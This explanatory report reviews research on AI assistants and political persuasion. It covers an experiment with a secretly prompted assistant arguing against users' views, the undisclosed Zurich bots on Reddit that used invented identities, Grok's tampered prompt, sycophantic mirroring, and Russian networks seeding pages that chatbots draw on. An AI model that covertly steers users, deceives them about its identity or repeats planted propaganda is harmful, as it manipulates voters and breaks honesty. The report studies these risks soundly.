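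The closest evidence comes from the British survey, in which 62% of respondents in 2024 saw chatbots as politically neutral. The rest saw either a left-wing or a right-wing lean, with no statistically significant difference in size between the two groups. People who think all assistants are neutral have no political reason to choose one over another. But the question was about chatbots in general and was asked before Grok was well known in Britain, so opinions of particular products may differ more.

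The usage data also suggest that people are unlikely, for now, to choose assistants by their politics. More than nine in ten conversations have nothing to do with politics, so most people will presumably choose an assistant for its other uses. Johnson already used ChatGPT to plan meals and look for jobs before he asked it about his ballot. Newspapers are different because politics fills much of their pages and readers can see their leaning on the front page.

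Some people do want a partisan assistant, though. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the most popular chatbot was the one that shared both the user's party and the user's opinion. It was free and had no other drawbacks, so the result doesn't show that people would give up a better assistant for it. They may not have to if a general-purpose assistant will adopt their outlook on request, since that removes one of the main reasons to switch.

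People could also sort themselves by accident. If programmers preferred one assistant and small-business owners another, the two groups would probably differ politically even if nobody chose for political reasons. This would affect polarisation in the same way as deliberate sorting. Researchers would therefore need to ask people which assistant they use most and how they vote, and combine the answers with tests of what each assistant says. Asking people why they chose their assistant would help predict whether the pattern will grow.

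### What happened on Reddit after ChatGPT's release

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) instead looked for changes in what people write about politics. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, they analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 people on r/politics, the largest political forum on the discussion site Reddit. The posts and comments came from the three months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and from the same six months a year earlier.

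To measure political slant, the researchers counted phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress used more often in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), then classified each commenter as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by the average score of their comments between June and the start of December 2021.

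Like Free Systems, they then used difference-in-differences, but they compared against an earlier year instead of other states. They subtracted the change in slant after 30 November 2021 from the change after 30 November 2022, which should remove anything that happens every winter. On a scale from −1 to +1, liberal-leaning authors' comments became more liberal by 0.003 and conservative-leaning authors' comments became more conservative by the same amount, while neutral authors' comments hardly changed. Most comments score very close to zero, so this shift was enough, according to the paper, to move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its own side.

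Hostility and toxicity both fell over the same period. Toxicity, a computer model's estimate of the share of readers who would find a comment rude or threatening, dropped by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173. These measures describe the tone of comments, and people can write politely about a party they detest, so the measures are only a rough substitute for affective polarisation.

Wang and colleagues attribute the growing distance to sycophancy. Replies that looked machine-written leaned further towards the post they were answering than other replies did. This made a liberal's reply more liberal when the post came from a liberal, and more moderate when it came from a conservative. The first effect was stronger. This differs a little from mirroring, because the AI would be agreeing with the post being answered, not necessarily with the user.

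The researchers also say their results show a change in what people posted, not in what they believed. ChatGPT had no memory feature at the time, so the study provides no evidence about personalised assistants in particular.

The finding on slant has a more serious problem. The period used to classify authors, June to the start of December 2021, includes all three "before" months of the comparison year. Some authors will have counted as liberal partly because they happened to use more Democratic phrases than usual in those months. They would then drift back to their normal level, and this regression to the mean could look like polarisation a year later. For example, a made-up author might have a normal slant of −0.010 that never changes, but have had an unusually liberal autumn in 2021.

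| Year | September to November | December to February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 (comparison) | −0.020 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| 2022–23 (ChatGPT's launch) | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0 |

Subtracting the first change from the second gives 0 − 0.010 = −0.010. The author seems to have become more liberal after ChatGPT's launch, although only the comparison year was unusual. Conservative authors would seem to have become more conservative for the same reason.

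This would produce much of the pattern in the paper. It would move both sides away from the centre by similar amounts and leave neutral authors roughly where they were. The effect would be strongest among people who post rarely, because an average of a few comments depends more on chance. The paper found that the shift was about four times larger among less active authors, which the researchers attribute to their greater use of ChatGPT.

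Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false launch dates and found no similar polarisation, which is good evidence against a long-running trend or an effect of the midterm elections. It doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because most of the false dates don't coincide with the end of the classification period, and with a date exactly one year earlier, regression to the mean would look like moderation. Classifying authors only by their comments from June to August 2021, before either of the compared periods begins, would be a simple check. Until somebody does this, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT increased polarisation.

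The evidence that AI wrote the comments is also indirect. The researchers used a detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote each comment, and they labelled the lowest 30% as AI-assisted. The average comment scored only 28.6%, even though three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed, so the detector evidently misclassified much human writing as AI-generated. Changes in its scores over time may still be informative, and less active commenters did start writing longer and more predictable comments after ChatGPT launched. But the label covers many comments written without AI, so the finding about agreeable replies may partly reflect a style of human writing.

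The classification problem doesn't affect the fall in hostility, because the researchers did not group authors by how hostile they were. But people may have calmed down because the midterm elections were over. The elections took place on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's launch, so the comments from that autumn cover a national campaign that had ended by winter. There were no midterms in 2021. Hostility also fell in comments that the detector classed as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-written comments had improved everyone's manners, but the end of the campaign could also explain this.

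## A field experiment on covert persuasion, and what it implies for elections

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers gave voters an assistant for everyday tasks and secretly told it to argue against one of each voter's opinions whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, they measured how much those opinions had changed.

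### Twelve weeks with a custom-built assistant

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, so they could control its system prompt. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used an AI could bring a "handoff document" from it that listed their preferences and instructions, so the new assistant could be personalised from the start.

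For four weeks, all participants used an assistant that had no instructions about the policy the researchers planned to test. The researchers paid them to do small tasks with it, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. Over the next eight weeks, the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

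| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view when it saw an opening | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against the person's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it, it appeals to people in both parties, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, bills and automation. AI companies also have some interest in UBI as a response to unemployment, so one of them might plausibly promote it.

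The assistant had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on money, work or a similar subject, then mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences arguing against the user's view of it. It could do this at most once per conversation and had to leave UBI out if no natural opening arose.

| Measure | Covert, over eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions about UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
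| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no item | 1 pp | 21 pp |

The covert effect on the index narrowly passed the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance, but its 95% confidence interval just touches zero. On the yes-or-no item, the interval runs from −1.6 to +3.7 points. The researchers also detected no effect in seven weekly surveys during the treatment. The covert effect was therefore very small and may have been zero, while a single open conversation moved people about ten times as far.

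### Why the covert arguments did so little

The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. In response, they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggestions for conversations about money to the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention.

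The assistant would have had even fewer chances to persuade users on other subjects. Economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A company that wanted to shift opinion on abortion this way would have had very few conversations in which to do it.

Rarity explains only part of the result, though. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% because some mentions of UBI didn't argue that side.) If the instruction affected only the people who heard such an argument, the group's average effect combines their shift with zero for everybody else. Dividing by the share reached gives the effect on those people:

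0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, from unrounded figures, which is less than a fifth of the overt effect. If the people reached had moved as far as people did in the overt conversation, the group average would have been 0.36 × 0.51 ≈ 0.18 SD. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weaker message reduced it by a further factor of five.

The message was weak partly because it was short. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. But more mentions didn't seem to help. People whose earlier conversations suggested many chances to bring up UBI heard more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those with few, but their views shifted no further.

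Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because participants answered the questions straight after it, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. These people were not a random subset, so the figure is only suggestive.

The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as the effect on immigration attitudes in Chen and colleagues' experiment, it would have been about 0.2 SD after five weeks, still six times the covert effect.

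Hidden persuasion had a much larger effect in a pilot on the same platform, where people were already talking about the subject. This suggests that secrecy itself was not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly told to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health and to give the others a balanced account. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the difference was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

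### What users noticed

Even this restrained assistant made a worse impression than the unmodified one. People in the covert group were more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were each between 0.11 and 0.13 SD and only just statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

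Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to be both effective and undetected, since arguing harder would make the persuasion more obvious. People did rate the overt chatbot 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn. But it is uncertain how much business a company would lose through covert persuasion. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay. A drop of 0.14 points on a five-point scale of willingness to continue might not worry a company whose users store all their work in its product.

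### How far the result carries

Some aspects of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual. UBI is a little-discussed policy, and the researchers paid people to keep chatting and added features that steered users towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers wrote a deliberately gentle prompt and did not train the model to persuade or feed it slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month before the treatment, whereas many people have used theirs for years. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

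The sample was also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and 52% of those randomised were registered Democrats, while 16% were Republicans.

The assistant also argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of UBI towards each other, whereas a company trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way. Because no version of the assistant agreed with its users, the experiment provides no evidence on whether months of agreement would polarise them.

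### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

An earlier attempt to test AI persuasion outside a survey became a scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used dozens of accounts and checked the comments before posting them, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that some accounts had invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

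The main objection was that nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company banned the accounts.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but said that the principal investigator had received a warning. The researchers decided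 not to publish.

A draft that had already circulated described the AI comments as three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. The measure was the "delta", which a post's author awards to a comment that has changed or significantly challenged their view. The Decoder reports that the bots received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one for every 13. If the draft's ratio is right, human commenters received one for roughly every 40 to 80 comments.

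That ratio is a poor estimate of persuasive power. People choose which posts to answer, and many write only a quick sentence, so the average human comment is not a strong baseline. Posters can award a delta for a good challenge that didn't change their opinion, and nobody checked whether changed opinions lasted. Some of the persuasion may also have come from the invented life stories.

The figures suggest that AI comments could pass as human and win over some people who had asked for counterarguments. They provide little evidence about voters who haven't asked for any. The forum's users also knew that commenters were trying to change their minds, though they didn't know that some of the commenters were AI.

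### Trials around a real ballot

Other researchers have tested chatbots that inform voters without taking a side. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, recruited 1,463 Californians in October 2024 and gave them either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from the guide. Each person used their assigned source to answer a quiz on one of three ballot measures, about the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes.

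Chatbot users correctly answered 89% of the questions that required reading deep into the guide, compared with 76% for people who had the guide. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, the two groups did equally well on a quiz they took without either source.

The chatbot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people said they had voted. But only about 900 people answered the survey after the election, too few to rule out large effects on the vote. On rent control, for example, the estimated effect on support was +8.6 points, with a plausible range from about −5 to +22. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that a chatbot can help people understand a ballot measure than that it doesn't change their votes.

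Participants could keep using their chatbot or guide after the first survey, and the researchers sent them a reminder with a link. Only about one in seven chatbot users returned to it in the following week, even though an election was coming and many of them had found the tool helpful. This result is less prominent than the study's main finding but more useful for judging how many people an assistant can reach.

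### Getting people to talk to a political chatbot

Velez and colleagues explain their result with the same two steps as Chen and colleagues, receiving a message and accepting it. Chen and colleagues also tried to find out how much a campaign would have to spend to get people to receive a message.

In one of their survey experiments, with 5,267 people, a conversation with a chatbot was no more persuasive than a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models are more persuasive than advertisements, according to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). But people have to choose to talk to a chatbot, whereas an advertisement plays before the video they wanted to watch.

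The researchers placed advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering a $1 reward lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation. Even with the reward, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

To estimate the cost per vote, the researchers assumed that each conversation would raise support by a lasting 5 percentage points. At $3.68 per conversation, that gives about $74 per vote ($3.68 ÷ 0.05). The estimate falls to $53 with the reward, and to $48 with recruitment through a survey platform. They estimated that winning a vote with ordinary video advertisements costs $100.

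This comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey is assumed to survive in real life, where people barely pay attention. The median estimate from twelve experts was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median estimate, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through the survey platform engaged with it more than those who came from the advertisements.

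### From exposure to votes

The same two steps, plus fading, give a rough estimate of how far an assistant could shift an election. Suppose someone steers a popular assistant towards one candidate, and 10% of voters discuss the election with it. Surveys cited in Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* suggest that 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, so the 10% figure assumes that nearly all of those people use the steered assistant.

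Suppose also that each conversation moves a voter by 3.9 points. That is how far a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters in the American election experiment, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Finally, suppose that 40% of the shift lasts until the vote. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, support for one policy rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher a month later. The shift across all voters is then:

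0.10 × 3.9 × 0.40 ≈ 0.16 points

The table changes one input at a time, then combines the three most favourable values.

| What changes | Voters reached | Shift (points) | Share that lasts | Effect across all voters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 3.9 | 40% | 0.16 |
| A campaign has to recruit people with advertisements | 0.9% | 3.9 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Stated vote replaces candidate preference | 10% | 2.1 | 40% | 0.08 |
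| The vote is on a policy, as in the British experiments | 10% | 9.4 | 40% | 0.38 |
| The conversations take place on the eve of the vote | 10% | 3.9 | 100% | 0.39 |
| Half of all voters use the steered assistant for politics | 50% | 3.9 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Policy vote, eve of the vote and half of voters | 50% | 9.4 | 100% | 4.7 |

The inputs are rough. The 3.9-point figure is for candidate preference, not votes, and comes only from people who favoured the other candidate. The row based on stated votes is probably the most realistic for a presidential race.

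If the 0.16 points did represent voters switching from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by twice as much, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In a race with a million votes, that is about 3,100 votes. A shift of that size would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, which decided the presidency, but few elections are as close. George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes out of almost six million.

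California's ballot measures of November 2024 are a more typical test. The closest of the ten listed by Ash and colleagues was the proposal to raise the minimum wage, which lost by 2.7 points. Reversing the result would have required 1.34% of voters to switch. If each conversation shifted voters by 3.9 points and 40% of that effect lasted until the vote, someone would have had to reach 86% of voters. Reaching about 14% would have been enough if each conversation shifted voters by 9.4 points and took place just before they voted.

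The field experiment provides a separate check for covert steering, with an estimated effect of 1 point that already allows for people who never encountered the subject. If half of all voters used an assistant secretly steered on a ballot measure, and it had the same effect on them, the result would shift by about 0.5 points. That could decide a measure with a margin below 1 point, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or several times larger.

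### The case for calm, and a reply

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, thinks AI is unlikely to swing elections soon. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that political views are hard to change, messages compete for scarce attention, and people discount what they don't want to hear. He worries more that people may lose faith in elections because they believe AI has swayed them, even if it hasn't.

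The strongest evidence for his view comes from campaigns. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay he wrote with Sacha Altay, cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. It also cites a study in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters each received an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effects. Repetition alone evidently doesn't make a weak message persuasive, which fits what Velez and colleagues found.

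One reply is that chatbots are now much better persuaders than the people campaigns employ. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. After coaching, the human experts could match it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The researchers say the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*).

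However, this doesn't answer Simon's point about attention, because everyone in those experiments was already in a conversation. And if canvassers barely change votes in general elections, a chatbot could be three times as effective and still change very few votes.

A better reply is that the shortage of attention mainly constrains outsiders. A campaign has to find voters and persuade them to chat, but a company that runs a popular assistant already has their attention whenever they ask about the election. It wouldn't need to slip the election into a conversation about household bills, as the assistant in the field experiment did. Velez and colleagues respond that people who raise politics themselves are probably the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. That is likely in a presidential race but less likely in a little-known local one.

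There is no sign so far of large effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, yet he finds no evidence that it works outside studies. This is evidence against shifts of 5 or 10 points, which pollsters would probably notice, but much weaker evidence against a shift of half a point, which ordinary polling error would hide. To measure a shift that small, researchers would need to randomise what an assistant tells people who ask it about a local race, and then find out how they voted. In a real election, that experiment could change the result.

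## Reported attempts to steer assistants or use them to target voters

Journalists, researchers and AI companies have exposed several attempts to steer assistants or to use language models to influence voters. In the best-known case, the steering came from inside the company that runs the assistant. In other cases, outsiders tried to influence what assistants read, or campaigns and states used models to write their messages. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these attempts changed public opinion, so they provide little evidence of whether such attempts work.

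### Grok's remarks about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told users of X for a few hours about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Velez and colleagues mention similar replies to people asking about sinus treatments.

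xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not name the person responsible.

The change is well documented, but the motive is not. Musk had earlier accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", as SpaceDaily reported, but no public evidence ties him to the edit. One user received a reply from Grok stating that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject. Language models often produce made-up explanations for their own behaviour, so the reply is poor evidence of who gave the order.

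A single edit to Grok's prompt steered its answers without any retraining. The change was easy to notice because Grok replies publicly on X and was bringing up South Africa in conversations about baseball. A similar instruction in a private app might have gone unnoticed for months if it had applied only to questions about South Africa.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for biased answers that February, according to The Decoder. Two such changes in three months suggest that its controls were weak, whoever made the edits.

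Because the prompts were public, outsiders could see in July 2025 that a new line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler in public replies. xAI removed the line and apologised, but blamed a separate code change that included an instruction to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. If that explanation is right, the episode was closer to an extreme case of mirroring than to steering. Outsiders also can't use published prompts to check post-training, where a company could build in a political slant without writing it down as an instruction.

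Governments may also try to steer an assistant by pressuring its operator. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes official pressure on AI companies over the negative facts their chatbots share about the president. Two legal experts told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position because of a 2024 Supreme Court case about a New York regulator who had pressured insurers to stop serving a gun-rights group. But a company can give in without going to court, and a small change in post-training would be much harder to spot than Grok's outburst.

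### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Campaigns have long tried to improve how candidates appear in Google searches, and some now try to do the same in chatbot answers, a practice called answer-engine optimisation. A chatbot with web search looks up relevant pages and bases its answer partly on them, so a campaign can influence the answer by publishing pages that the chatbot will find and use.

Six months before the 2026 midterms, NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, interviewed more than a dozen strategists and found that most had barely started trying to influence what chatbots say. One exception was American Bridge, a liberal group that collects damaging information about Republican candidates. It had begun publishing this information in a form that chatbots can search easily, though its president said, "Nobody has written that playbook yet." Two former analytics chiefs from Kamala Harris's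 2024 campaign had built a tool that tracks what three chatbots say about candidates and which sources they use.

Campaigns have reason to care how assistants describe candidates. When a NOTUS reporter asked ChatGPT whether moderate Republicans should support Roy Cooper, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in North Carolina, it called him "a poor fit" for those who want fiscal conservatism or traditional law-and-order policies. For an undecided voter who asked the same question, that answer would come close to a recommendation against him.

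The progressive organisation Run for Something later launched CampSight, a tool that asks chatbots about a candidate as a voter might, then suggests changes to the candidate's website. It can pose as different voters, such as a single mother concerned about childcare or a retiree concerned about Social Security. The organisation cites the example of Tom Steyer, who spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and came third. According to NOTUS, the organisation's case study attributes his defeat partly to chatbots, which ranked him sixth among candidates on the cost of living and on education funding. But the ranking doesn't show how many voters asked a chatbot or changed their minds because of the answer. The chatbots may simply have reflected the same news coverage and Reddit threads that voters were reading.

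NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of what leads chatbots to cite a candidate, done for Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats. The study found that in Georgia's Senate race, chatbots repeatedly used the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. On the economy, chatbots explained the Republican message more coherently than the Democratic one, which the study attributes to the Republicans' more consistent framing.

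The study also estimates that chatbots get 650,000 prompts about politics a week, which looks too low unless it defined politics very narrowly. In September, politics came up in 5.75% of conversations on Claude. If the share were the same on every assistant, 650,000 political prompts would imply only about 11 million conversations a week in total. About half of American adults use chatbots, so the real total must be far higher.

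Much of this work is harmless, and some of it helps voters. Amanda Litman, cofounder of Run for Something, said that for a while chatbots left out the Democrat when asked who was running for the Senate in Mississippi, because there was little well-structured information about the candidate. A clearer website would have corrected the error. Opposition research is more worrying. Its claims may all be true, but a campaign group chose them to damage one candidate, and a voter who reads only the chatbot's summary may not notice their source.

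### How often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), written for the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports that the network had published more than 15 million articles in 47 languages by late October 2026 and was adding about 18,000 a day. France's agency against foreign digital interference linked the network to an IT firm in occupied Crimea that the European Union sanctioned in July 2025.

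Many researchers infer that the network's pages are aimed mainly at machines, because it publishes so many of them and automated programs can easily collect them. The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian operation. According to the newsletter International Intrigue, leaked documents obtained by Bloomberg describe 200,000 German web pages designed to influence the sources AI uses.

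NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, raised the alarm in March 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. A month later, the academic study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 questions and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the false claims.

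The results of later audits vary just as widely. Miller's *AI Manipulation* and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) report that the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation and found that about one answer in six supported or amplified them. A further 31% used the claims without naming their source. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a rate of about 70%. The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), collected nearly 90,000 answers and found a rate below 10%.

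| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from Pravda sites | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | A mix of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| Miller (Demos) | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

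The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Suppose chatbots repeat propaganda in 70% of answers on subjects that no reliable outlet has covered and in 3% of answers on everything else. If one question in 20 is about such a subject, the overall rate is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 6%. Two audits of the same chatbots could therefore find rates of 70% and about 6% if one asked only about those subjects and the other asked the broader mix.

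Researchers call such gaps in reliable coverage "data voids". In the 416-answer audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, all in reply to NewsGuard's questions or to questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited the network. The researchers conclude that the citations reflect missing information rather than successful manipulation.

The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A propagandist would succeed most where nobody else has written anything, so both explanations predict the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately, for example by inventing a story too obscure for fact-checkers to bother with. Their evidence does show that a user has to ask an unusual question to come across this material.

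Auditors also disagree about what counts as repeating a claim. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation even when they had flagged the claim. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, NewsGuard did report debunks separately, at 48% of answers, and non-responses at 18%. But NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, so outsiders can't check how it classified the answers.

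Chatbots often give borderline answers. In a July 2026 test, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as the work of a real French magazine, then mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did not count answers like this as debunks, but still found that the six chatbots it tested debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods about three quarters of the time.

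NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, a comparison most of these audits lack. Chatbots left the falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less propaganda, even though chatbots sometimes repeat it.

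Propaganda could also get into a model through its training data, where it would be harder to remove. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl, up from 37 a year earlier (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. DFRLab says the articles will "almost certainly skew" future answers, but its evidence doesn't establish that. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items, and developers filter them before training.

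The model DFRLab tested was also too old to have been trained on most Pravda articles, so the group tried other Russian material. Given the opening sentence, the model completed a 2023 article by the state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not do this for articles from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl. Models evidently don't memorise every article in Common Crawl, and a model that can reproduce an article may still contradict it when a user asks about the subject.

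A government that controls its country's media may be able to steer assistants without fake websites. NPR describes research in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom.

Most of this research is about Ukraine and foreign affairs, but data voids exist in domestic politics too. A county judge's race or a ballot measure may get almost no news coverage, so a few well-made pages from one side could supply most of what a chatbot finds. People are also most likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in these contests.

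### GoLaxy and other influence operations

In 2025, two researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson have since made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The documents describe software that collects people's social media posts, builds a profile of each person and creates fake personas to deliver messages that fit the profile. GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025).

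The profiles are the best-documented part, but accounts of what GoLaxy did with them vary. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company "seems to be" running influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Record adds that the personas were "possibly" active in the United States. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) summarises the documents as revealing extensive operations aimed at Western social media. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denies answering to any government body, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). The documents suggest the company worked with senior Chinese officials, but nobody has confirmed direct government control, as GovConExec (2025) points out.

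The GoLaxy case resembles that of Cambridge Analytica, whose claims about psychological targeting were also stronger than the evidence for them. Personal information added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in the British experiments, so if GoLaxy's personas work, it is more likely because software can run a great many of them cheaply. A profile of a member of Congress has other uses, such as finding out whom that person listens to.

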